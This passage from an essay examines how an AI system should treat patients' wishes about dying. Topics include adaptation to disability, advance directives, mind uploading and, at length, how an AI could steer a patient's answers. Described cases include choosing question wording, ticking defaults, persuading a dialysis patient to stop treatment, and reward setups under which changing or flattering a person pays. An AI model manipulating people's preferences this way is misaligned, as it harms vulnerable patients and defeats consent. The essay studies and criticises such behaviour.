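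Harvard School of Public Health's *Attempters' Longterm Survival* mentions a 37-year follow-up with a higher figure, 13%, but still describes the long-term outlook as relatively good. It says this outlook fits the observation that suicidal crises are often short, even when the underlying problems last much longer.

These studies can't show what would have happened to people who died at their first attempt. *Suicide Attempt as a Risk Factor for Completed Suicide* (2016) did include such people. It identified 1,490 people in one Minnesota county at their first suicide attempt that came to medical attention, whether or not they survived it. Forty-eight died at that attempt, and 33 of the 1,442 survivors (2.3%) later died by suicide. Perhaps many of the 48 would also have recovered the wish to live, but the survivors' later lives can't establish that.

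Being alive ten years later also does not prove that someone wants to be. Some survivors may still wish to die without acting on it, and others may have recovered because of the help they received. In the Minnesota study, survivors with a follow-up psychiatric appointment had about a fifth of the odds of later suicide compared with those without one, though the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. Of the 33 later suicides, 27 came within a year. Someone in a crisis therefore needs care that continues for months.

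The figures strongly support the delay test's recommendation to pause in a crisis. They apply much less to Victor, who is terminally ill and keeps asking for help to die. Half of the people in the Minnesota study were younger than 24. It would be a mistake to use 7% in the delay test as the chance that his wish will last.

### Lives that look worse from outside

People often expect life with a severe disability to be much worse than those living it say it is. In a 1994 study, Gerhart, Koziol-McLain and colleagues asked American emergency staff to imagine surviving a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18% thought they would be glad to be alive, while 92% of people with such an injury said they were glad to be alive. Albrecht and Devlieger called this pattern the disability paradox in 1999. In their interviews with 153 disabled people, just over half of those with serious and lasting disabilities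 rated their quality of life as good or excellent.

Locked-in syndrome leaves a person conscious but almost completely paralysed, often able to communicate only by moving the eyes. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, say that patients report a better quality of life than their relatives and caregivers assume.

*Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports a survey of 65 of these patients. Seventy-two percent said they were happy and 82% were satisfied with their personal relationships, although only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important. Yet 58% would not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped, and 7% wished for euthanasia. If everyone answered both questions, at least 30% were happy and would still refuse resuscitation.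 So an AI can't assume that a happy patient would accept every treatment that might prolong her life.

Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, compared the quality of life ratings of 39 patients who answered surveys in both 2007 and 2013. Nearly three-quarters reported a quality of life that was stable or better, and how disabled they were in 2007 did not predict how they felt in 2013. But the second survey could not include patients who had died since the first, some of whom may have refused treatment because they found life unbearable.

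One of two possible explanations for why healthy people and patients disagree is that healthy people misjudge what life as a patient would be like. Tomas, a hypothetical carpenter, has always said he would rather die than be paralysed. A year after an accident paralyses him, he says he is glad to be alive. He may have pictured himself lying in bed and missing his workshop, but forgotten that he would still spend his evenings arguing with his brother about football. If so, better information could have corrected his earlier view.

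Or perhaps his forecast was accurate and his standards changed. He knew he would still have his brother and the football, but he lived for making furniture. After the accident he gradually stopped caring about furniture and came to care more about his family. The earlier Tomas made no factual mistake for anyone to correct, and he might regard the later Tomas's contentment as part of the loss.

Most real cases probably involve some of each. Asking Tomas in detail, before any accident, what he thinks his days would be like and comparing his answer with what patients report could reveal a mistake. If he already expects to be content and still refuses, telling him how many patients are happy gives him no new reason to change his mind.

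### A contented patient who once refused treatment

In 1991 a medical student named Andrew Firlik described Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he visited regularly. She painted the same picture again and again and read a mystery novel without keeping her place, and she was one of the happiest people he had known. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed her in *Life's Dominion* (1993) and imagined that years earlier, while competent, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure.

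Dworkin thought that giving Margo the antibiotics would violate her autonomy. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life good as a whole. Someone may reasonably care how her life ends, just as she cares whether she was a good mother, even if she won't be aware of it at the time. Margo can still enjoy things, but she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole. Her directive reflects the only such view she has ever had, so Dworkin thought it kept its authority.

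Dworkin thought we respect people's choices, even ones that are bad for them, because this lets them shape their lives according to their own character. His argument therefore doesn't depend on Margo having judged her interests correctly. He allowed that there might be other good reasons to treat her, but denied that treating her would respect her autonomy.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that Dworkin's theory would make questionable policy. When a patient refuses an operation, her doctor can explain the alternatives and she can change her mind. But a healthy woman can sign a directive about dementia without talking to anyone who knows what it is like, and once she has dementia she can't use what she learns to revise it. Many people don't think of their lives as a story that needs the right ending, and prefer to take each day as it comes. Above all, Dresser argued that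 the patient with dementia has interests now. Margo enjoys her life, and letting her die of a curable illness would take that away for the sake of concerns she no longer has.

The evidence about disability supports Dresser's worry that healthy people refuse treatment because they misjudge what life would be like. But Dworkin can suppose that Margo made no such mistake and wrote, "I know I may be perfectly happy, and I still don't want to be kept alive like that." Dresser's point about ignorance would then be much weaker, and the dispute would be about whether a past judgement can outweigh present enjoyment.

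Dresser seems right about a directive that never mentions the possibility of contentment. We can't tell whether its author would still have refused treatment if she had expected to be happy, and if doctors wrongly let Margo die, nobody can undo the mistake. A directive that explicitly addresses her contentment has a much stronger claim to be followed. Even then, doctors should hesitate if she shows that she wants to go on living, for example by talking eagerly about a visit next week. Those signs may not amount to a competent decision, but Dworkin's case is easiest to accept when Margo expresses no wish about living.

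### Experiences that change what a person wants

The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that some experiences, such as becoming a parent or going to war, are transformative. People can't know beforehand what such an experience will be like, and it changes the preferences they would use to judge it. Living on a ventilator may be similar, and so may developing dementia, though people rarely choose to develop dementia.

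In *Uncomfortable Decisions*, Paul Bloom and L. A. Paul consider how a predictive AI could help people make such choices. Suppose someone must choose between becoming a dentist and becoming a pianist, and an AI predicts that she would report +4 happiness as a dentist and +2 as a pianist. Either career would change what she cares about, and she would be glad of her choice afterwards. L. A. Paul argues that the higher score doesn't show that dentistry would give her what she wants now, because becoming a dentist may only replace her present preferences with ones that are easier to satisfy.

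Bloom, a psychologist, is less troubled. He thinks people want a life with happiness, purpose and meaning, and would accept the AI's help in finding it if they trusted the data and made the final choice themselves. If measuring only happiness leaves something out, the AI can measure meaning as well. Paul agrees that people want to make such choices themselves, so neither position supports letting the AI choose.

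Imagine that a system predicts both versions of Tomas perfectly and records how each would rate the two outcomes.

| | Living with paralysis | Dying now |
|---|---|---|
| Tomas before the accident | −5 | 0 |
| Tomas a year after the accident | +4 | 0 |

The system could show the healthy Tomas how likely he is to become the man in the second row and which of his fears are unfounded, but it couldn't show him which row doctors should follow when deciding whether to save him. Adding the rows together wouldn't settle this either, because that assumes both versions of him should have an equal say.

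Krister Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* sets out the principle that only the feelings of the person leading a life count. This principle would favour the second row, but Bykvist applies it to lives of equal length and leaves out cases in which the person doesn't exist. If doctors let Tomas die after the accident, the man who would have been glad to live never comes into being, whereas if they save him, they help to create the person who approves of what they did. His approval is evidence that his life is good, but it can't show that his earlier refusal had no authority.

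Bykvist also distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence from desires that express ideals. For example, someone may want to be married only if he would still want it once married, whereas he may want to be honest in the future even if he stops caring about honesty. If Tomas refuses life with paralysis only because he expects to hate it, his refusal should lapse once he finds that he doesn't. If he refuses because he wants to live as a craftsman or not at all, being content later doesn't remove his reason for refusing. A system could ask him while he is healthy which reason he has, though he may not be sure.

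### When to rely on an old statement

People who take a patient at her word rely on an old statement only when she can't make a new one, so while Maria is competent, her answer today replaces whatever she said last year. A system should ask again after a new diagnosis, a stay in hospital or a marked change in mood, since people often change their minds then. If there is time, it should also ask on more than one day before anyone acts on a new refusal of life-saving treatment. But asking constantly would produce accidental contradictions, and might wear her down until she gave whatever answer made the questions stop.

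Once a patient permanently loses capacity, her directive should normally stand, because it was her decision and nobody else has a better claim to make it. Its age alone is not enough to set it aside. Doctors have more reason to doubt it if she wrote it before a treatment existed, or if it depended on a prediction about her life that proved false. The form could ask whether she would still refuse treatment if she later seemed content.

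Change over time is a harder problem for anyone inferring wishes from choices. Tomas's twenty years of carpentry show what he valued before his accident, so a system that gave those years full weight might infer that he has nothing left to live for. After a major change in someone's health, the system should give much more weight to choices made since then. If the person has had no chance to choose, it should report that the person's wishes are unknown.

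For people who prefer reflective wishes, a refusal becomes weaker evidence as it ages. Suppose that each month 3% of the patients still refusing a treatment change their minds and never change back. After three months 91% would still refuse, after four months 89%, and after a year 69%. If a wrongful death is nine times as bad as unwanted treatment, doctors need more than a 90% chance that the patient still refuses before they withhold treatment, so they should ask again after about three months. The 3% rate is invented, and refusals may well last longer. An old request to stay alive needs much less checking, because doctors who act on it by mistake can usually stop treatment.

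A paternalist can reasonably use the evidence on adaptation to suggest that Tomas try living with his injury for some months before he decides. Most patients like him are happy, but some are not and he may be one of them, so it would be unreasonable to force treatment on him indefinitely. The evidence gives even less support to ending the life of someone who wants to live, because she has that wish now, even if it may fade next year.

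If Maria's illness gets worse, the system should ask her again, on a day when she is breathing comfortably, about living and about its use of predictions. Until she answers, it should keep following what she has already said about both.

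## Whether an AI would change the wishes it is meant to follow

Illness and experience change people's wishes about death, but a system that asks a patient what she wants may also change her answer. If it has a good model of her, it can predict the effect of each question. Suppose a hypothetical patient, Irene, has kidney failure and depends on dialysis. A system could ask whether she would like to continue the treatment that keeps her alive, or whether she wants to go on spending three days a week attached to a machine. Both descriptions are true. If the system predicts that she will say yes to the first question and no to the second, its choice of question determines her answer.

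Irene's answer is normally evidence of what she wants because the person asking can't determine it in advance by choosing how to word the question. If the asker can, her no shows only that some wording leads her to say no. If another patient would refuse dialysis however a nurse worded the question, his refusal is still evidence of what he wants. So a model that can steer people's answers can also identify the people whose answers depend too much on wording to act on.

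Each of the four views relies on evidence that a system could produce itself. The system can prompt a statement, as it might with Irene, or steer choices. If it offered Maria only early appointments at a distant clinic, it could later count the ones she missed as a sign that she didn't want treatment. Someone who relies on reflection has to decide what the simulated Nadia reads first, and her view of ventilators may depend on that decision. A paternalist may argue that people are grateful afterwards, but Williamson's robots could have said the same of everyone whose brain they had altered.

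A machine could also talk Irene out of wanting to live before arranging for her dialysis to stop. She would then have no frustrated desire, just as Tom had none because he no longer wanted to eat when he went to bed. Any objection therefore has to be about how she stopped wanting to live.

### A box that is already ticked

Small changes to an advance directive form can change what people choose. Halpern, Small and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days*, randomly assigned 515 seriously ill American patients to one of three forms. One form had comfort care and refusals of life support already selected, another had life-extending care selected, and the third had nothing selected. Patients could change any of the selections. Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*,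 had earlier run a pilot of the same comparison with 132 patients who had incurable lung and chest diseases.

| Option already selected on the form | Chose comfort care, 2020 trial | Chose comfort care, 2013 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort care | 63.5% | 77% |
| None | 49.5% | 61% |
| Life-extending care | 37.5% | 43% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 26 percentage points in the trial and 34 in the pilot. These figures cover only patients who returned a valid form, which in the trial was 264 of the 492 the researchers analysed. If we count everyone else as not choosing comfort care, the trial's three figures fall to 33.9%, 28.5% and 22.0%. The form made no difference to how long patients stayed out of hospital, where they died or the other clinical outcomes. The form might matter more if a system acted on every directive automatically.

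*Structuring healthcare advance directives* found a similar pattern among Chinese patients with advanced cancer. When comfort care was preselected on the form, 32.6% chose it, compared with 16.3% when it wasn't. For life-extending care, the figures were 66% and 37.2%.

Halpern and colleagues suggest that patients may not have deep-seated preferences about these choices. Some patients may also have read the ticked box as a doctor's recommendation. If Irene has no settled wish about dialysis, a system that asks her about it may create one and then treat it as her instruction.

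Ordinary forms and conversations can also change the wishes they are meant to record. Five Wishes, a widely used American directive, lists wanting life support as the first option in each of its scenarios, and people tend to pick the first option. *Ethics of default options for advance directives* mentions that clinicians can use language to encourage families to forgo resuscitation when its burdens outweigh its benefits. But a printed form pushes everybody in the same direction, and anyone can read it and complain. A predictive system could tick a different box for each patient, and nobody who saw only one of the forms would notice that they varied.

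### What AI can do in a conversation

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere have tested how well AI persuades people in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the position again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

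The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than the non-political chat did, and AI moved people 4.6 points further than the humans did. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

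The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the fundraisers by about 7p.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 such claims and did no better than debaters who had been coached against it. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with whether participants felt their partner had made things up.

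None of these experiments tested wishes about death. People risk almost nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and they may hold on to a wish to live much more firmly. A frightened, exhausted patient, though, may be easier to persuade than a healthy volunteer. The results show that AI can be very persuasive, but we can't use them to estimate how many patients it could talk into refusing dialysis.

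AI's effects also faded. Its effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. This helps if a decision can wait, but a patient who refuses a ventilator on the day she needs one may die that day. And if a patient signs a directive while she is persuaded, it can remain in force long after her opinion has changed back.

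### A machine that needs a yes

"Friendship Is Optimal", a novella by a writer who calls himself Iceman, imagines what a much more capable persuader might do. An AI called CelestAI has instructions to satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies, and it runs a virtual world where it can do this. It may upload people to that world only if they agree, so it works to obtain their agreement. (Whether the resulting pony is still the person who agreed is a separate question.)

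The rule gives people some protection, since CelestAI can't upload anyone who keeps refusing. But it covers only whether a person says yes, so the machine is free to look for whatever will get her to agree. A machine that predicts people well can use each refusal to work out what to try next. It can also change her circumstances, since each friend who uploads gives her one less reason to stay. If she agrees once her whole family has gone, she may be sincere, and right that little is left for her outside, even though the machine brought that about.

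Iceman later argued that language models work nothing like CelestAI, partly because they learn human values from text. But training a system to score well on satisfying people may be enough to give it a reason to change them, even if it doesn't resemble CelestAI.

### When changing a preference pays

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out this problem formally. Most methods for training AI to serve people assume that a person's reward function, the rule that scores outcomes for them, stays the same. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the person's cognitive state θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. When the system takes action a in situation s, the probability of what comes next is

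T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

where s′ is the new situation and θ′ is the person's new cognitive state. One action can therefore change both the outcome and the person who judges it.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates the idea and scores the first one −100, but seeing it changes him, and he scores each later one +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them breaks even after two steps and gains from the third onwards. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a simple class of cases in which the change is permanent. If the changed person is easier to satisfy on average, a system that adds up scores this way and plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to change them.

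A wish about death can give the same result in two steps. Irene wants to continue dialysis, though it exhausts her, so she scores each month of it at 4. The system could arrange two months of dialysis. Or it could spend the first month persuading her that stopping would be peaceful, then stop the dialysis in the second. She dislikes being persuaded and scores the first month at 1. By the second month she wants to stop and scores that month at 10, whereas the earlier Irene would have scored it at −20. Looking back, the persuaded Irene is grateful and raises the first month's score to 6.

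| Preferences that count | Continue dialysis | Persuade her, then stop |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at each step | 4 + 4 = 8 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Her earlier preferences | 4 + 4 = 8 | 1 − 20 = −19 |
| Her later preferences | 4 + 4 = 8 | 6 + 10 = 16 |
| Those she would have had without the system's influence | 4 + 4 = 8 | 1 − 20 = −19 |

The bottom row assumes that Irene would have kept wanting dialysis if the system had left her alone. Suppose instead that her illness would have led her to want to stop by the second month. Persuading her would then score 11, but leaving her alone and stopping when she asked would score 4 + 10 = 14. In this example, a system that counts her uninfluenced preferences gains nothing by persuading her.

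That makes uninfluenced preferences seem like the right ones to count, but once the system has talked to Irene for a month, nobody can observe what she would have wanted without those conversations. Counting only uninfluenced preferences would also exclude changes she might welcome, such as a therapy chatbot relieving her despair.

If a system counts earlier preferences instead, it can hold people to wishes they have outgrown. Tomas said he would rather die than be paralysed, and this rule would ignore that he is now glad to be alive. The rule can even reward a system for changing someone. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that served his original ambition would persuade him to become a poet and keep him at it, however miserable he became.

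Counting people's later preferences gives a system the most freedom to manipulate them. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots comes close to doing this, because people rate answers after reading them, and a system can earn better ratings by flattering the raters.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a much stricter rule. The system may follow a plan only if, under every set of preferences the person could come to have, they would rate the plan at least as good as doing without the system. This protects Irene, because the Irene who wants dialysis would object to stopping it. But it could also deny Victor the help to die that he has asked for, since he might come to want to live. They compare eight rules in all and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system may often do nothing.

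A system could also plan over a shorter period. If Bob's system planned only two steps ahead, it would gain nothing from converting him. But some influence is rewarded immediately, as with clickbait, and persuading someone to refuse urgent treatment doesn't require a long plan.

### Limits on how far a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, assume that AI will inevitably shape what people want, so they suggest that designers place five constraints on how it does so. A system should not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants and her deeper commitments. She should still endorse what happened when she looks back on it. The system should stay within a budget for how far it changes her preferences, and should not make her factual errors worse. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

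The budget is the easiest to write down. Let θ(t) be her preferences at time t, and let d measure the distance between two sets of preferences. The constraint is

Σ d(average θ(t) with the system, average θ(t) under a baseline) ≤ B, summed over time,

with another limit on how large the difference may be at any one time. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the distance measure and the size of B open, and these choices matter enormously. For a patient, the baseline could be no conversation at all or a conversation with a good nurse. If Irene is almost evenly torn about dialysis, a change small enough to fit any useful budget could still decide whether she lives. Averages can also hide large changes. If a system tossed a coin and then pushed her hard towards living or towards dying, the two pushes could cancel out, and the formula would record no influence at all.

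The other constraints have gaps too. If a change only had to reduce inner conflict, a system could talk someone who wants both to live and to die, as some nursing-home residents do, out of either wish. Requiring her later approval wouldn't protect her if the system produced that approval, and she couldn't give it if she were dead. A rule against factual errors would exclude many of the false claims in the persuasion experiments, but it would allow both of the questions put to Irene.

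The instruction to keep options open seems the most useful for wishes about death. While there is real doubt about what Irene wants, it favours continuing her dialysis, since she can stop later. Kanwal and Tran present all five constraints as a starting point for research, and so far these are more a list of things to measure than a design a hospital could use.

### Telling fair influence from manipulation

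A rule against all influence would stop doctors from correcting a patient's mistakes or treating depression. We need some way to distinguish these kinds of influence from what the system might do to Irene. An obvious test is disclosure, meaning whether the influence lasts once the person knows about it.

Halpern and colleagues tried this in their pilot. After patients had returned their forms, an investigator explained the pre-selected options, read their choices back and offered to change them. Only two of 95 patients wanted to reconsider. One changed only who would make decisions for him, and the other never sent back a new form. Patients were also highly satisfied with the planning, whichever form they had received. But the form had still affected what many of them chose, even if they were perhaps all happy with their choices. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often come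 to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preferences were weak. So a system should disclose its influence before the patient answers. It could also ask her again later with the opposite box ticked, and treat a changed answer as a sign that she hasn't made up her mind.

Thinking harder may not do much to counter an AI's influence on a person's wishes. *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* describes a randomised trial in which some seriously ill hospital patients were encouraged to deliberate and others had to answer quickly. Their preferences about life support did not differ. The trial didn't test whether deliberation can undo persuasion, but its result is a reason not to assume it can. AI's effect on political attitudes faded over months, so time away from the system may help more than thinking over what it said.

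Independent advice helps only if it doesn't come from the system. A nurse who reads out the system's summary is still passing on its influence. She also shouldn't have to out-argue the system, since world-champion debaters couldn't. She should talk to the patient alone, preferably before the system does. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only strangers, and they note that AI may not be more persuasive than people the listener already knows and trusts. A doctor who has treated Irene for years might therefore be harder to outdo.

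The most demanding test is whether the person would accept the process if she understood it. A man who agrees to treatment for depression may know that it could take away his wish to die, and want it partly for that reason. Irene would probably be furious to learn that a system had tested a hundred questions on a model of her and chosen the one most likely to make her give up dialysis. But a system can't apply this test by predicting that she would approve, because that again replaces her consent with a forecast, and it can't wait to ask her until after it has changed her mind. Someone should ask her beforehand what kinds of influence she accepts. She might want the system to correct her mistakes about dialysis but not to raise the subject of stopping.

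Maria told the system not to act on predictions about her, which rules out choosing a question because of how she is likely to answer. Her doctors should therefore use a question about ventilators that people wrote for all patients, without consulting any model of her. It may still slightly favour one answer, but nobody will have picked it for its effect on Maria. The doctors should take the same care when they ask whether she still objects to predictions, because a system could otherwise look for the wording most likely to get her permission.

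## What counts as dying when a mind can be copied, altered or simulated

Taveira (2025), in *From Carbon to Silicon*, imagines a patient who has hours to live after a car crash. Her doctors can either scan her brain and upload her mind to a supercomputer, which will then run a new body that has no brain of its own, or transplant her brain into such a body. The transplant is more conventional but dangerous. She wants to survive, but to choose between the procedures she first needs a view of what surviving involves.

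A system that has agreed not to let her die has the same problem. If she goes where her brain goes, the scan kills her and the transplant may save her. If she goes where her memories and character go, the scan may be the safer choice. The system can't stay neutral, because any advice it gives assumes an answer. People have rarely had to settle this before, since a person's body, brain and memories nearly always stop together. (Severe dementia is the main exception.)

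### What makes someone the same person

Two copies of a novel can be called the same because they are exactly alike. A battered copy is the same book its owner bought twenty years ago in a different sense, because it is one book that has changed over time. Theories of personal identity concern the second sense. Someone who asks not to die wants to still exist next year herself, and it isn't obvious that a new person exactly like her would satisfy that wish.

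On the bodily view, a person is a living human animal and lasts as long as the animal does. She was once an embryo with no memories, and she could one day lie in a coma with none. A narrower version ties her to her brain alone. Bernard Williams gave an argument for the bodily view in 1970. Suppose a man tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, but that he will first wipe your memory and give you someone else's. Most people would dread losing their memories and still fear the pain, as if they expected to be there to feel it.

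On the psychological view, a person survives if her mind continues, even in another body. John Locke imagined a prince's memories passing into the body of a cobbler, and thought everyone would see that the resulting person was the prince. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) develops a modern version based on direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a belief or desire. Connectedness from one day to the next is strong if there are at least half as many connections as an ordinary person has over a day. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. A woman of 80 may remember nothing of being six, but she is continuous with the child if each day of her life was strongly connected to the next.

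On the further-fact view, survival depends on something beyond body and psychology, such as the persistence of a soul. The view fits the feeling that "will it be me who wakes up?" must have a yes or no answer, even when everything else about the patient is a matter of degree. Its drawback is that no examination of the patient could reveal the answer.

### One scan and two copies

Sofia, a hypothetical 58-year-old with an incurable disease, has six months to live and tells a system not to let her die. The system can scan her brain in enough detail to copy every memory and habit, but the scan destroys the brain. It goes ahead, and an hour later a computer is running an upload that remembers making the request, thanks the staff and asks for Sofia's daughter.

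On the bodily view, the system has killed Sofia six months early and made something that thinks it is her. On the psychological view, she has survived, provided that a computer can have a mind at all and that a scanner is an acceptable way of passing on memories. Some psychological theorists accept only the normal cause, a continuing brain, and would say she is dead. On the further-fact view, she has survived only if the further fact was transferred with the data.

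The upload's gratitude doesn't show whether Sofia survived. An accurate copy of her will claim to be Sofia whichever account is right, because it has her memories. If the scan killed her, she can't object, and the copy will still report that all went well.

Now suppose that technicians start a second upload from the same scan in another building. Sofia can't be identical to both uploads, because they would then be identical to each other, yet someone could switch one off while the other kept running. There is also no reason to identify her with one rather than the other. Many psychological theorists therefore add that a person survives only if she has a single continuer. But then Sofia survives if the technicians start one upload and dies if they start two, so whether the first upload is Sofia depends on what happens in another building.

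Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, whatever their cause, rather than identity. In his example, surgeons transplant the two halves of a man's brain into two bodies. The man would have survived if only one transplant had worked, so Parfit asked how a double success could count as a failure. By the same reasoning, what matters can hold between Sofia and both uploads. David Lewis tried to defend the importance of identity. He held that if there are two people after such a division, there were already two before it, sharing a body, so Sofia's request would have come from two people.

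A system that applied Parfit's conclusion crudely might treat copies as expendable. It might run both uploads for a year, then delete one to save electricity on the grounds that Sofia lives on in the other. By then, one upload might have spent the year with Sofia's daughter while the other learned Portuguese. Whichever the system deletes, a year of someone's life is lost, and that matters even on Parfit's view. Deleting one within a second of starting it would lose far less. Even so, if an upload is a person, it can refuse, and the other's survival doesn't entitle the system to ignore the refusal.

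The same applies if a gentler scanner leaves the original Sofia alive. Parfit discussed a similar case, in which a man learns that he will soon die while his replica lives on, and argued that this is about as good for the man as ordinary survival. Perhaps Sofia would agree, but she might also be glad of the upload and still want to live out her six months.

### Slow changes to what a person values

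Suppose that nobody scans Sofia and a system cures her disease, but an implant also alters her values and interests a little each day, so that 99% of her psychological connections last from one day to the next. If the lost connections never return, about 5% of the original ones remain after 300 days, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Each day's loss is far too small to break continuity, so on Parfit's definition she is still psychologically continuous with the woman who asked to live, although she has almost none of that woman's values and interests.

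| Account | One upload after a destructive scan | Two uploads | Values rewritten over 300 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily | Sofia dies | Sofia dies | Sofia survives |
| Psychological, any cause, one continuer | Survives | Dies | Survives |
| Further-fact | Nobody can tell | At most one is Sofia | Nobody can tell |
| Parfit on what matters | Nearly all preserved | Preserved twice | Mostly lost |

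If connectedness is what matters, a system could keep Sofia's heart beating and preserve her psychological continuity from day to day, yet still destroy most of what she wanted to save. It would not have let her die on any particular day. So a promise to keep someone alive needs to limit how far the system may alter her.

Ordinary life also changes people greatly, and few want to stay exactly as they are. Yudkowsky speculates that a future society might require a six-year-old mind to grow into an adult one before choosing what to become next. He is interested in whether an adult could then choose to return to the psychology of a six-year-old. Such an adult would stay alive on the bodily view, but very little of who she was might remain. Sofia's implant is worse than either case because she never asked for it.

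### What philosophers and the public think

The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked professional philosophers about two cases in which the original brain does not survive. In one, a teletransporter rebuilds the person from new matter, and in the other, a digital emulation replaces the brain. The figures are the percentages who accepted or leaned towards each answer, excluding those who skipped the question or didn't know the issue.

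| Case | Survival | Death | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Mind uploading | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

On personal identity in general, 43.7% favoured a psychological view, 19.1% a biological one and 14.9% a further-fact view. Psychological views are therefore much more popular than the belief that a person survives uploading. Some of their supporters probably doubt that a computer can have a mind. That would also explain why more philosophers think a person survives the teletransporter, which rebuilds a living brain. Only 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey, and the uploading result is based on 1,017 answers, so the exact percentages matter less than how deeply philosophers are divided.

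Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, asked 128 members of the public about uploading their minds. The participants spent an average of 71 minutes on a website about two fictional uploads. If their body were dying, 38% said they would upload through a process that destroys the brain. In an online study of 82 people in 2020, just over a quarter said they would, and almost twice as many said they would not. The later study had no control group, and its participants had just watched clips from a television drama and a video game in which uploaded characters go on talking and making plans, so the rise may owe more to the clips than to any change in public opinion.

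Most respondents wanted to remain an original, though 28% would also accept surviving as a copy. Most saw an upload's existence as a new chapter and a minority saw it as a direct continuation, yet the majority thought it would be a life worth living. They valued being there for loved ones after death more than any other benefit. An upload might well comfort a daughter even if it isn't her mother. Someone who agrees to a scan for that reason may not be asking to survive at all, and a system would misread her consent by treating it as a view about whether the upload would be her.

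Many participants also worried that they would be unable to stop living, and one compared immortality to a life sentence. When asked to choose, 41% preferred to decide for themselves how long to extend their lives, while over a third preferred to live forever. Anyone who offers to upload a person therefore has to tell her whether the upload will be able to end its own life.

### Mistake or preference

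Omar, one of three people who refuse uploading, thinks an upload is like a video of him, which can repeat what he has said but can't learn anything new. If uploads like those in Sofia's case existed, he would be wrong, and he could learn this by talking with one for an afternoon.

Grace knows that an upload would talk, learn and joke as she does, but she believes that no computer can feel anything. If she is right, the scan would replace her with something that acts like her and feels nothing, and she has an excellent reason to refuse. Her belief is about a fact, but nobody knows how to check it. An accurate upload would insist that it had feelings whether or not it did, because Grace would insist that she has them.

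Henrik accepts that his upload would be conscious and remember his childhood. He wishes it well but doesn't regard it as himself. He wants the animal sitting in his chair to go on living.

It's hard to name a fact that Henrik has missed. On Parfit's view, once we know everything about the bodies and minds involved, we can describe what happens in different ways, but there is nothing more to discover about whether Henrik survives. Parfit would still say that Henrik cares about the wrong thing. Mark Johnston replied that ordinary self-concern never rested on a deep metaphysical fact, so it doesn't lose its justification when we learn that there isn't one. A better brain scan wouldn't resolve their dispute, because they disagree about what is worth caring about. If survival does depend on some further fact, as some theories hold, Henrik may be mistaken, but nobody could show him the evidence.

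Johnston's reply seems right, at least about what a system may assume. If Henrik wants to live as a craftsman or not at all, his refusal resembles Tomas's, and more information about his future happiness wouldn't answer it. The system should correct Omar, tell Grace that the question is open, and leave Henrik alone. It should be equally careful with people who say yes. Someone who expects to fall asleep in hospital and wake up inside a computer, because that happens in films, has mistaken a disputed theory for a description of the procedure.

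### What each of the four views permits

Anyone who takes people at their word will need to ask them whether an upload would count as their survival, which most people have never considered. "Don't let me die" neither authorises nor forbids a destructive scan. If Sofia says an upload would count as her survival, the system may help her after telling her that more than half of the philosophers surveyed would call it her death. If she says it wouldn't, the system must not scan her. Once an upload exists, it can speak for itself, and anyone who regards it as a person has to take its word as well.

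If a person dies before anyone has asked whether she wants her brain scanned, scanning it after that can't shorten her life. Storing the scan keeps open the possibility of running it later, although she might have objected to that too. Running it is a much bigger step, because it may create someone who has to live with the decision, and deleting that person would mean killing them.

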